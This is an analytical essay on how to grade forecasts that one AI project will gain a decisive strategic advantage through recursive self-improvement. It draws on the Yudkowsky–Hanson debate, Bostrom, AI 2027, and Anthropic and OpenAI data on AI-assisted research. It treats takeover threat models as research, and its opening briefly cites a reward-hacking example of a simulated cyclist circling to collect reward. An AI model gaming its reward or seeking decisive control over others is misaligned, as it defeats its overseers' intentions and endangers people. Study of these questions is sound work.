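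How much credit the theory deserves for predicting such failures is a separate question. A commenter on the essay by Barnett and colleagues pointed out that researchers already knew of systems that earn rewards in unintended ways. In an experiment published in 1998, a simulated cyclist received a reward for riding toward a goal and no penalty for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles. A prediction that the whole field would have made can't support one theory over another. The philosopher Imre Lakatos likewise gave theories credit only for novel predictions.

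### Whether the claim has moved

The replies are weakest against the charge of rewording. One passage accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of calling all evidence compatible with their theories. S.K. replied that nobody knows of a goal that would be safe to give a superintelligence, which may be true but doesn't address the accusation.

The blogger SE Gyges makes a stronger form of the accusation in *Against Doom & Pause AI*, arguing that believers in inevitable doom should at least have modified their case when AI turned out to need enormous resources and developers found it fairly easy to convey human values to language models. Since their position hasn't changed, SE Gyges infers that it was never based on evidence and that "the goalposts will always move".

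This inference is too quick, because an unchanged conclusion can hide a drop in confidence, and people may have had other reasons for holding it all along. The accusation that Yudkowsky never makes clear predictions in advance is also exaggerated. He admitted his mistake about the distance from village idiot to Einstein, and he was on the winning side of a bet about the Mathematical Olympiad. But these predictions were about how fast AI would improve, so they do not show that he could predict what AI would want, which is the subject of the book.

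### Early tests of a decisive lead

Supporters of the forecast that one project will gain a decisive lead can avoid much of this problem by saying beforehand what would count against each premise. Evidence against any of the five premises could appear before anyone agrees that self-improvement has begun.

| Premise | Early observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| 1. A small team can build an AI able to start improving itself | The most capable AI needs resources that only very large organizations have |
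| 2. AI changes the economy little before then | AI earns large sums while people still do most AI research |
| 3. Recursive self-improvement begins | AI does a growing share of AI research, but progress does not speed up |
| 4. The leader then gains faster than rivals can copy | As progress speeds up, rivals' delay shrinks at least in proportion |
| 5. The gap becomes a decisive strategic advantage | Organizations with large technological leads repeatedly fail to turn them into control over others |

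The evidence against premise 1 is already strong. SE Gyges notes that the computers needed to train a modern AI would not fit in a basement, and estimates that only about five companies do frontier research. More efficient algorithms or hardware could change this, which SE Gyges considers the weakest part of the argument. Christiano's revenue calculation is an early test of premise 2.

Premise 3 is hard to refute unless it comes with a date, because something that hasn't happened yet could still happen later. The observation in the table would weaken the premise, because it would be evidence that research gets harder at least as fast as AI gets better at it.

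The early test of premise 5 is weak because the leads observed so far are tiny compared with the 10,000-fold productivity gain that Christiano thought a project might need.

Premise 4 has a more informative test, but only when the pace of progress changes. If capability went from doubling every year to doubling every three months, a rival six months behind would have to cut its delay to six weeks just to keep the capability gap from widening. If rivals managed this, it would be evidence against premise 4, while a widening gap would be evidence for it. If the pace stays the same, a close race is little evidence of what would happen if progress sped up.

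## Whether the early forecasts were conditional as written

People who call the forecast of a decisive lead untested assume that it was always conditional on AI improving itself. The forecasters can fairly say that this condition has not been met only if they stated it at the time, not if their defenders added it later. The early texts contain both conditional and unconditional statements, sometimes in the same essay, so each has to be assessed separately.

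### Four kinds of statement

Suppose a forecaster writes, "If an AI becomes able to improve itself, it will leave all the others behind." Her forecast is explicitly conditional, so graders have to treat it as a called-off bet unless an AI gains that ability. If she adds that some AI will do so by 2040, she has also predicted that the condition will be met. If 2040 passes without such an AI, graders can penalize her for the date, but the conditional forecast is still open.

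She might instead write, "Some day, one AI will leave all the others behind." This forecast has no deadline and no condition that could void it, so it can stay unresolved for as long as people develop AI. Or she might write that a team of ten will build the AI on ordinary computers. That claim is about how developers will reach the trigger, and graders can already compare it with events.

A forecaster who leaves out the condition commits herself to more. If she gives "some day, a trigger and then a lead" a 60 percent chance, she must give the trigger at least 60 percent, because the chance that two things both happen can't be higher than the chance of either one. She must also give at least 60 percent to a lead if the trigger occurs. An explicit conditional would have committed her only to the chance of a lead after the trigger.

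### Yudkowsky's headline and his argument

Yudkowsky's best-known statement of the forecast is on page 235 of his debate book with Hanson, in an essay dated December 1, 2008. He wrote that "at some point in the development of Artificial Intelligence" a fast, local increase in capability was likely, and that "fast" meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. The sentence gives no date, and it contains no "if" that would make the forecast conditional.

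The argument behind it is conditional. Earlier in the debate he had told Hanson that an AI working on itself would follow a curve that was "either flat (below a certain threshold) or FOOM (above that threshold)" (p. 52). He compared asking a weak AI to improve itself to telling a chimpanzee to rewrite its own brain (p. 62). A new AI would be "a baby" that would stall almost at once if left alone, so its programmers would have to keep improving it until it could take over the work (p. 249). In another comment he told Hanson that most AIs would never take off, and that a process feeding on its own output could stay stuck "for a billion years". His December 11 list of positions is also conditional, since he expected the jump to be fast "if it happens at all" (p. 403).

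The early forecasts already included the condition, so Yudkowsky's defenders can fairly use it to defend premise 4, that the leader gains faster than rivals can copy. He kept the idea of a critical threshold in his 2013 technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Christiano liked most of that report but complained that Yudkowsky assumed the threshold more than he argued for it.

Yudkowsky also held that the threshold would come no later than, and probably well before, the point where an AI slightly beyond human ability could write its own textbook on AI theory (p. 403). If an AI could write such a textbook and still gained little from working on itself, he would have been wrong about the threshold, and could not say that the AI had yet to reach it.

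Yudkowsky called self-improvement the biggest factor in a sudden jump but "nowhere near being the only such factor" (p. 259). Humans and chimpanzees share most of their DNA, which he took as a light hint that general intelligence might become far more powerful "once the last gear is added". He also thought a sudden gain in hardware could produce a jump. He imagined an AI on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to carry out the improvements it already had in mind. If it took over the internet's poorly defended computers and gained 10,000 times as much computing power, it might work only ten times as fast, but that would cut the fifty years to five. Each improvement would then also run on far more hardware and make the next one easier. Defending his forecast as untested because no AI yet rewrites itself therefore addresses only one of his routes to a sudden jump.

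His remark that improvements would "stay put" if AI designs remained incompatible is another explicit conditional (p. 281). He then considered the opposite case, in which many AIs trade improvements with one another, and argued that humans would still be left behind because nobody can upgrade a biological brain that way. Graders should count a shared takeoff of that kind against him even though he discussed it here, because a few pages earlier he had put it among the outcomes he didn't think were "allowed" (p. 275).

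His claims about the road to the trigger have had mixed results:

- He thought that "a small pool of programmer-teachers, and later a huge pool of e-data" would be enough to teach an AI (p. 402–403). Large companies build the leading systems, which counts against the first half, but those systems do learn from enormous amounts of online text.
- He doubted that anyone could build an AI with humanlike skill in one demanding job, such as biology research, that could not also learn many others. He compared it to a world economy that could make toasters but not dishwashers (p. 277). Today's leading models are general, as he expected.
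- He suggested that a person writing code is like someone without a visual cortex trying to paint (p. 261), which implies that AI should have an unusual advantage in programming. Christiano objected in 2022 that AI was learning to program in much the same way as people do, and that its skill was growing about as fast as its other skills.
- He suspected that a mind roughly comparable to a human one could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or even from 1996 (p. 256–257). This is hard to grade because it is about what someone could build. Huge data centers show that developers haven't found such a design, but they can't show that none exists.

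Yudkowsky gave few numbers because he thought his theory was strong enough only for "loose, qualitative conclusions" (p. 20), such as that progress should speed up once much faster minds do the research. This is honest, but it means he can't earn credit for precision. Hanson did list one dated forecast that both men seemed to accept, that machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century (p. 25). If this meant a 60 percent chance spread evenly over the years to 2108, less than 11 percentage points of it would have passed by 2026. Even if nothing resembling machine intelligence existed today, the logarithmic penalty would be only about 0.11.

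### Good and Bostrom

Yudkowsky credited the idea of an intelligence explosion to I. J. Good (p. 27), a British mathematician who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine, the trigger for the explosion, within the twentieth century. That prediction failed, so his logarithmic penalty for it is above 0.69, the penalty for a forecast of 50%. His prediction of what would happen after someone built the machine is still untested.

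Bostrom was far more cautious about dates. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of *Superintelligence*, quotes his summary of expert opinion from p. 21 of the book. According to that summary, human-level AI had a "fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by mid-century, with some chance of arriving considerably sooner or much later, and it "may perhaps fairly soon thereafter" lead to superintelligence. This conditional forecast includes a prediction of when its trigger will occur, but the range of dates is so wide that graders can hardly score it before 2050.

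In chapter 4, Bostrom described how quickly a system's intelligence grows with a simple ratio (p. 65):

rate of growth = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Early on, most of the effort comes from people. Once the system contributes most of it, the effort can be written as c·I, where I is the system's intelligence and c is a constant. If recalcitrance stays the same, the growth rate is proportional to I and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, the two cancel and the system improves at a steady pace. If recalcitrance rises faster, improvement slows.

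The ratio is compatible with any speed of takeoff unless one also specifies how recalcitrance behaves. Bostrom took a fast or moderate takeoff seriously but wrote that a slow one "cannot be excluded" (p. 77). The ratio also depends on the assumption that more effort brings faster progress. Brundage notes that Katja Grace, who wrote the reading guides to Bostrom's book, found surprisingly little evidence of a strong link between a technology's funding and its rate of improvement.

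Chapter 5 adds the claim about the leader. In Brundage's summary, Bostrom argued that a single project "might" get far enough ahead of the others to achieve its goals worldwide. He thought the likelihood depended on the speed of takeoff. Christiano, his best-known critic, agreed in the comments on KatjaGrace's guide to the chapter that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. Without rapid change, Christiano saw little reason to think AI was exceptional. Both accepted much the same conditional but disagreed about how likely a fast takeoff was.

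KatjaGrace noted that, in Bostrom's theory, most of the system's improvement before the crossover comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving at a similar pace. On this reading, the theory predicts a fairly close race before the crossover, so today's close race isn't evidence against it.

### From Kokotajlo's paraphrase to *AI 2027*

By 2019 many people remembered the forecast without its conditions, leaving out both Bostrom's "might" and Yudkowsky's threshold. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) reported what he had often heard others say about "the original Bostrom/Yudkowsky paradigm". In their account, a single project builds a single AI, which goes through an intelligence explosion "all by itself" and gains a decisive strategic advantage.

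Kokotajlo marked the passage as a paraphrase, and the critics he was paraphrasing went on to call the picture "very unrealistic". The passage is therefore evidence of what they thought they were rejecting, and it is not a fair basis for scoring Bostrom or Yudkowsky. Kokotajlo's own claim was explicitly conditional but had a different trigger. He gave at least a 30 percent chance that one project could gain such an advantage even if AI progress resembled the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed.

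Kokotajlo later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario about a fictional leading AI company. It is far easier to grade than the older texts because it makes claims about what happens before the trigger, one of them with a date. In the scenario, the company's rivals are three to nine months behind it, and AI makes algorithmic progress 50 percent faster by around April 2026.

A grader also has to distinguish algorithmic progress from AI progress as a whole. One reader pointed out that algorithmic research accounts for only a bit more than half of AI progress, with most of the rest coming from larger computers. The 50 percent gain in algorithmic progress that the scenario predicted would therefore speed up overall progress by only about 25 percent. A grader who measured a 25 percent overall gain would be wrong to score it as half of what the scenario predicted.

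### Hanson by the same standard

Hanson's main forecast was also undated, and he said it had no condition. He counted about four earlier jumps in the world's growth rate, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. From their timing he concluded that another was "perhaps overdue" and would be substantially overdue in a century. The next jump would take a few years at most, and afterward the economy would double every week to a month (p. 22). When Yudkowsky objected, Hanson replied that he meant the estimate to be "unconditional" (p. 65), covering whatever innovation came next. He put the chance that the old pattern would not continue at between a quarter and a half (p. 24).

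Yudkowsky disliked Hanson's estimate because he thought the growth rate depended on the trigger. He could believe in a doubling time of about seven years if the next big innovation was a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, but he expected one much shorter than a month if it was an AI that rewrote itself. Hanson's estimate might be a sensible average over possible triggers even if it was wrong for each of them. But graders who know the trigger will want his estimate for that trigger, and Hanson said he was uncertain which innovations would bring which rates.

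Neither man's headline forecast has been refuted so far. The economy does not double every month, and no AI has suddenly left the rest of the world behind, but neither forecast has a deadline.

Hanson's claim about what would lead to the trigger has done worse. He guessed that emulations, working software copies of human brains, would arrive in two to six decades, before any AI that people designed directly (p. 26). That means between 2028 and 2068, so the date could still prove right, but the order already looks wrong. Nobody has emulated a human brain, while other kinds of AI write software and win medals for mathematics. Hanson's term for the alternative, "hand-coded", fits modern AI badly because modern AI learns from data, but modern AI is much further from a copied brain.

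This mistake affects the best-known numbers in the debate. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1 percent, and thought Yudkowsky put it at more than 10 percent (p. 26). Both figures combine a view about takeoff with a view about which technology comes first. Suppose such a jump was possible only if hand-coded AI came before emulations, and that Hanson gave hand-coded AI a 20 percent chance of coming first while Yudkowsky gave it 80 percent. Hanson's figure would then imply a chance below 5 percent of a sudden jump if hand-coded AI came first, and Yudkowsky's would imply more than 12.5 percent. A tenfold disagreement could shrink to a factor of 2.5. Neither man published the probabilities needed to calculate the actual gap.

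Hanson also made statements that apply after the trigger. In 2014 he wrote that he couldn't see how one project could increase its intelligence "vastly faster" than the rest of the world, because intelligence is a collection of many good mental modules and "there's no one place to improve it" (quoted in Brundage). The close race is consistent with this view, but equally consistent with Yudkowsky's threshold. In 2010 Hanson had compared minds to cities, which work well because people get many details right. He granted that a theory allowing vast gains in mental efficiency all at once would change the picture, but denied that one existed (p. 233), so this view was also conditional, with a trigger he did not expect.

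The table sorts the main statements, and its last column gives the premise that each one supports or disputes. Page numbers for Hanson and Yudkowsky refer to the debate book.

| Text | Wording, quoted or in brief | Kind | Premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Machines better than people design better machines; the first is likely before 2000 | Conditional with a predicted trigger | 3 |
| Yudkowsky, p. 52 | "flat" below a threshold, "FOOM" above it | Explicit conditional | 4 |
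| Yudkowsky, p. 235 | A fast, local jump is likely "at some point" | Undated forecast | 3 and 4 |
| Yudkowsky, p. 281 | If AI designs stay incompatible, improvements stay put | Explicit conditional | 4 |
| Yudkowsky, p. 402 | A "small pool of programmer-teachers" is enough | Claim about the road | 1 |
| Yudkowsky, p. 406 | Architecture is "mostly about deep insights" | Claim about the road | 1 |
| Yudkowsky, 2013 | Growth explodes past a critical threshold | Explicit conditional | 4 |
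| Bostrom, p. 21 | Human-level AI may come by mid-century, superintelligence "fairly soon thereafter" | Conditional with a predicted trigger | 3 |
| Bostrom, chapter 5 | A fast takeoff could put one project in control | Explicit conditional | 4 and 5 |
| *AI 2027* | Rivals are three to nine months behind | Claim about the road | 4 |
| *AI 2027* | Algorithmic progress is 50 percent faster by about April 2026 | Claim about the road | 3 |
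| Hanson, p. 10 | Tools need "thousands of small insights" | Claim about the road | 1 |
| Hanson, p. 22 | The economy will double every "week to a month" | Undated forecast | None directly |
| Hanson, p. 26 | Emulations come before hand-coded AI | Claim about the road | 1 |
| Hanson, p. 26 | Less than 1 percent for a sudden jump by one AI | Undated forecast | 4 and 5 |
| Hanson, 2014 | No project can improve "vastly faster" than the rest | Undated forecast | 4 |

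The explicit conditionals are mostly about premise 4, and the claims about the path to the threshold are mostly about premise 1, which fits the limits of the threshold argument. The defense that the condition was never met can't justify Good's date, and it doesn't apply to Yudkowsky's headline, which had no condition.

### Summaries sharper than the originals

One objection to this kind of sorting is that later readers make vague texts more precise than they were and then grade the precise version. This happened during the debate. On December 10, 2008, Hanson summarized Yudkowsky as saying that someone might soon design an AI that could go from unimportant to able to take over the world within roughly a week. Hanson estimated that this meant growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude (p. 397). Yudkowsky answered that twenty orders of magnitude in a week didn't sound right, except perhaps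 at the very end. He imagined some years of work to bring the AI to the critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of improvement before it had nanotechnology, and more after that (p. 400). That middle stage is 7 to 20 doublings, compared with about 66 in Hanson's version.

Hanson has had the same problem. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes him as expecting a gradual change like the Industrial Revolution, with inventions building on one another over decades or centuries, while Yudkowsky expected something "lightning-fast". But in 2008 Hanson forecast a transition of a few years at most, followed by an economy that doubles at least once a month. Few people today would call that gradual. His main disagreement with Yudkowsky was about whether one project would bring about the transition alone.

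Graders should use the forecasters' own words, together with any corrections they made at the time. This sometimes leaves two standards for the same person. Ten days after his headline, Yudkowsky allowed for a takeoff of two years. A two-year takeoff would therefore count as a miss for the headline and a success for his argument. Neither he nor his critics should get to choose between the two standards afterward.

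### How both sides restated their views in 2022

Yudkowsky's circle now puts less emphasis on recursive self-improvement. In a 2022 discussion, a colleague at his institute said developers might "fumble their way" to an AI that can do remarkable things before it does much work on itself. The colleague added that self-improvement should be easier to start in a cleanly designed mind than in the huge, opaque neural networks the field was building, but still guessed that some self-modification would be involved.

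The colleague thought the important conclusion had always been that a sufficiently smart AI would rapidly leave humans far behind, not that it would rewrite its own code. Several thresholds might set this off. They included self-improvement and whatever separates humans from chimpanzees, and there might be others that nobody could foresee. The colleague admitted that they and Yudkowsky had perhaps confused these thresholds in the past, and apologized.

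The 2008 texts partly support this restatement, since Yudkowsky had already named the difference between humans and chimpanzees as a separate factor. But he had also called self-improvement the sharpest break with the past, and the new version gives it a smaller role. If a sudden jump doesn't need self-improvement, the absence of self-improvement no longer explains why no jump has happened, so the forecast is harder to score as untriggered. The new version is also harder to refute, because nobody can check whether AI has crossed an unforeseeable threshold.

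In the same discussion, Christiano described a world with no decisive threshold. AI would surpass people at AI research at about the same time as at other work, perhaps after surpassing them at 15 to 60 percent of tasks. Advances in AI would speed up further advances well before takeoff, and since AI would improve AI through ordinary research, companies could share the results as they do now.

Christiano also made predictions that people could check. He expected that when AI doubles the pace of AI research, similar systems would be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars a year in other fields, and most likely about $1 trillion. This prediction is explicitly conditional, but researchers can try to measure its trigger. He also expected large laboratories, with computing budgets of at least hundreds of millions of dollars, to build the most powerful systems. This second prediction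 concerns development leading up to that point, and it has held up so far.

Christiano asked the other side for predictions about the next five years. A colleague on that side declined to make open-ended ones because their views about the near term were not very definite, but offered to predict the results of particular experiments before seeing them. The offer was reasonable, but it left several forecasts on record for the slow view and very few for the fast view. Christiano thought that if believers in a fast takeoff made no predictions, others could fairly judge the view by what they would have predicted if they had taken it seriously. Graders would then depend again on other people's paraphrases of the fast view, with the same risks as in 2008.

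The meaning of the trigger has also widened. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses "recursive self-improvement" "very inclusively", to cover cases in which humans still do almost all the work and cases in which the gains quickly fizzle out. A critic using that definition could say that the trigger has occurred without producing a decisive lead. But Yudkowsky rejected such a broad reading in 2008, when people told him that humanity was already improving itself. He insisted that inventing agriculture was different from rewriting one's own source code (p. 240). Graders of his conditional have to use the trigger he described, even if the term is now used more broadly.

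## Whether AI-assisted AI research since 2024 is the trigger

Since 2024, AI companies have handed a growing part of their own research to AI. In 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models wrote most of its code, and OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern". Anyone grading the forecast of a decisive lead has to decide whether this counts as the recursive self-improvement the forecast depends on.

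People define the term differently, so it doesn't determine whether AI-assisted research since 2024 counts as the trigger. According to a research note by METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, everyone agrees that the term refers to AI's abilities feeding back into AI development. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy apply it to any such feedback, while the researcher Nathan Lambert applies it only to feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic use it only for AI that can develop its own successor without people.

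### Four definitions

The broadest definition requires only that AI contributes to AI research. Researchers already commonly use *self-improvement* for techniques that meet it. *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026) lists models that revise their own answers, models that train on data they generated, and agents that rewrite their own code. But this definition is too broad, because almost every technology would meet the same standard. People design computer chips on computers and make machine tools with machine tools.

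A stricter definition requires AI to do most of the research. This is close to Bostrom's crossover, the point after which a system's progress comes mainly from its own work. But "most" needs a unit, since a share of the code is very different from a share of the ideas. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra avoids choosing a unit with a test she calls parity, the first point at which removing the AIs would slow progress more than removing all the people (quoted in Cunningham 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*). If a laboratory works four times as fast with AI as without it, removing the AI would leave a quarter of its present pace. The laboratory therefore reaches parity once its AIs alone could sustain more than a quarter of that pace.

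The trigger could also be defined as the point when AI makes a laboratory's overall progress at least twice as fast, for a sustained period, as it would have been without AI. Nobody can observe how fast the same laboratory would have moved without AI, and progress may also double because a company bought more chips or hired more people.

The strictest of the four requires the process to sustain itself, which means each gain must lead to a further gain at least as large. If r is the size of each gain relative to the one before it, r must be at least 1. Below that, the total levels off at 1/(1 − r), counting the original gain as 1. An r of 0.5 is enough for a sustained doubling, so a laboratory could double its pace and still be far from the threshold. The next table shows how the total builds up.

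| r | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 3.4 | 6.9 | 9.6 |
| 1.0 | 4.0 | 11 | 31 |
| 1.1 | 4.6 | 18.5 | 182 |

After three rounds, a process that will fizzle out at 0.9 looks much like one that will run away at 1.1. Developers have to train and test each new model before it can help with the next. If that makes a round take six months, reaching the third column takes five years.

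### Fast progress and self-sustaining progress

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, works out this threshold in more detail. His version of r is a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease:

R = χ · a / σ

Here a is how much a gain in AI's research ability could raise later research productivity, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, review and training, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Money and computing power do not appear in the formula, so in Burtsev's basic model a laboratory that doubles its budget moves faster but has the same R. Rapid progress therefore does not prove that the process sustains itself, and a process that has just crossed the threshold may look like ordinary acceleration for some time.

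Crossing the threshold doesn't guarantee a fast takeoff either. At r = 1.1 with two rounds a year, the extra gain grows by 21 percent a year and takes more than three and a half years to double. At r = 2, it quadruples every year. Yudkowsky's nuclear pile runs away quickly just above its threshold only because a generation of neutrons takes a fraction of a second. Forethought similarly argues that AI's abilities can approach infinity at a finite date only if the time each loop takes rapidly approaches zero.

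Burtsev also shows that a group of laboratories can cross the threshold even if none of its members would alone. Suppose each gain at either of two laboratories yields 0.6 of a further gain there and 0.5 at the other. Gains at either laboratory would die out if it worked alone, but together the two have an r of 1.1. If either stopped sharing, the pair's r would fall to 0.6. This kind of trigger fits poorly with the forecast of a decisive lead, because the process depends on the leader's discoveries reaching its rival. Yudkowsky's conditional was about an AI working on itself, so a grader should look for an r of at least 1 within a single project.

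The threshold may also hold only for a while. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes "growth spurts", in which AI improves one part of the work but not the rest. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use one unit of computing power. If AI cuts one of them to a hundredth of a unit, the total falls from 2 to 1.01. Efficiency almost doubles, but cutting that process to zero would add only another 1 percent. Some parts also have a natural ceiling. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

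Such a spurt could meet the strictest definition for a few months and still leave the leader with only a small advantage. It might also improve only what Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities, such as optimizing code, where results are easy to check. An AI company could then get much better at AI research before its systems got much better at anything else, and its lead would give it little power outside the laboratory.

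### Anthropic's figures

Most of the public evidence comes from the AI companies, which choose what to measure and publish. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its codebase in May. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its programming tool Claude Code. Anthropic thinks the figure is conservative, because its records miss some of Claude's work and people did not write all the remaining lines by hand.

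Lines of code are a poor measure of research. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which the company says is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In March, it asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, than they would without AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Limiting the question to those projects helps because it excludes cleanup and side projects that people start only because AI makes them easy. But respondents still had to guess what they would have produced without AI, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

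METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, casts doubt on such polls too, citing research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys. METR also objects that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before automating all of it. The absence of full automation is therefore weak evidence that research hasn't accelerated.

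Anthropic also gives each model it releases code that trains a small AI and asks the model to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved roughly a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns against treating these results as speedups of real training, because they depend on how inefficient the starting code was. People also set the goal and the measure of success in advance.

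In a more open-ended test, teams of Claude agents worked on an AI safety problem: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents designed all the experiments themselves and closed 97 percent. They worked a total of 800 hours, about ten times what two people work in an ordinary week, and the computing cost $18,000. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

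Anthropic says Claude is still worst at choosing what to work on. To test Claude's judgment, the company collected 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64 percent.

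Cunningham and colleagues list this among the best evidence for acceleration, reporting that Mythos Preview "beat humans 64% of the time". They leave out how Anthropic picked the moments. On another 127 moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time. The rise from 51 to 64 percent is evidence that the models improved, but it doesn't show that Claude has better research judgment than the people it works with.

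### The share of research that Claude "leads"

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype index that covers research as a whole. It uses a scale from the research organization Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1 percent in March, so the change took five or six months. AI collaborated or led in more than 90 percent of the work, but it did not reach AL5 in any part that Anthropic measured.

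The word "leads" implies more autonomy than the scale does, since a person still gives the instruction and oversees the result. Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and its own models did the rating. If those models overrate the work of models like themselves, the figure is too high, but the February figure would also have been too high unless the bias changed as models improved.

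Shares can also mislead because they include work that nobody would otherwise have done. Suppose a team has 100 tasks, all led by people, and Claude then takes on 35 small extra jobs. Claude now leads 26 percent of the tasks, but the original 100 take as long as before. Anthropic has described extra work of this kind, in which Claude made over 800 fixes to a class of errors in April 2026. The engineer in charge thought the job would have taken a person four years.

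By Cotra's test, Anthropic had not reached parity in August 2026, however much of the code Claude wrote. If its researchers really produce four times as much with AI, removing the AI would cut the company's pace by three quarters. Removing all the people would stop any work that needs a human instruction, which at that time was all the work that Anthropic measured.

### OpenAI's research intern

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gave a similar account of how the company uses AI in its own research. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A year earlier, chief executive Sam Altman had set September 2026 as the deadline for this goal. The next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

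OpenAI deserves credit for meeting a dated target, but it both set the target and judged whether it had succeeded. The definition leaves people to direct the research. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes the system as a "parallel execution layer" around human researchers, who decide what needs doing and delegate limited parts of it. It adds that OpenAI's headline figure of 3.1 workdays measures how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

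In July, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Growth that large suggests that the company finds the AI useful. But OpenAI didn't give the starting share, so the rise could have been from 0.01 to 1 percent. Cunningham and colleagues think spending of this kind is probably still low compared with spending on salaries and experiments.

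### From faster coding to faster research

Speeding up one part of research speeds up the whole by less. Suppose coding takes 30 percent of research time and AI makes it five times as fast. Coding then takes 6 percent of the old total and everything else still takes 70 percent, so a project takes 76 percent as long as before and research is about 1.3 times as fast (1/0.76). Even instant coding would make research only about 1.4 times as fast (1/0.7). To double the pace with coding five times as fast, the laboratory would have to make everything else about 1.6 times as fast.

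This is Amdahl's law again, and Anthropic says it has run into the problem. As Claude writes more code, human review has become a bottleneck. Computing power is another. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10 percent of its research computing for the final training of its models and the rest for experiments. Writing an experiment's code in an hour instead of a day doesn't make the experiment run faster.

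The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how much a fourfold gain for researchers would speed up the company's research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. Suppose researchers' work also makes up a third of research effort. If the other two thirds take as long as before, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of about 1.3. If the company can rearrange its work to take advantage of faster researchers, as economists often assume, the factor is the cube root of 4, or about 1.6, which is still below two.

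These factors are close to the prediction in *AI 2027* that its fictional company would make algorithmic progress 50 percent faster by around April 2026. If the fourfold figure is right, the scenario did fairly well. If the true gain for researchers was twofold, the same calculation gives a factor of 1.2 to 1.3, and the scenario predicted the speedup too early.

Progress itself shows no clear sign of a doubling in pace either. Anthropic points out that the length of the tasks AI can complete has been doubling about every four months, whereas it used to double every seven. That is 1.75 times as fast, which is still less than double. Some of the speedup may also come from larger computers and bigger teams, since the supply of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year and the staff of leading AI companies two- to threefold. AI's own contribution is therefore probably smaller than the total speedup.

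### An estimate of r

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and METR researchers, have made the most direct attempt to find out whether AI research sustains itself. They avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" in their technical work because people use it in so many ways. Instead, they ask whether AI would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and computing power stopped growing. In a simple version of their model, the answer depends on r, the product of three links.

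The first link is how much research effort improves algorithms. They measure progress in algorithms by the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, which they estimate falls to a third each year. Research effort has also roughly tripled each year, so they set this link at 1. The second link is how much AI improves when algorithms do. Making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The third link is how much each point adds to research effort, which they know least about. For r to reach 1, this link must be about 1/6.5, so each point has to make research roughly 15 percent more productive.

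Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. In this model, Anthropic would therefore be at the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 percent more productive.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was new and studies could not clearly show that AI helped programmers. One influential study found that it slowed them down. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If AI went from no help to the fourfold gain that Anthropic's researchers reported, each point added 9 percent. At 15 percent per point, the gain would have been about ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it appears to be getting stronger.

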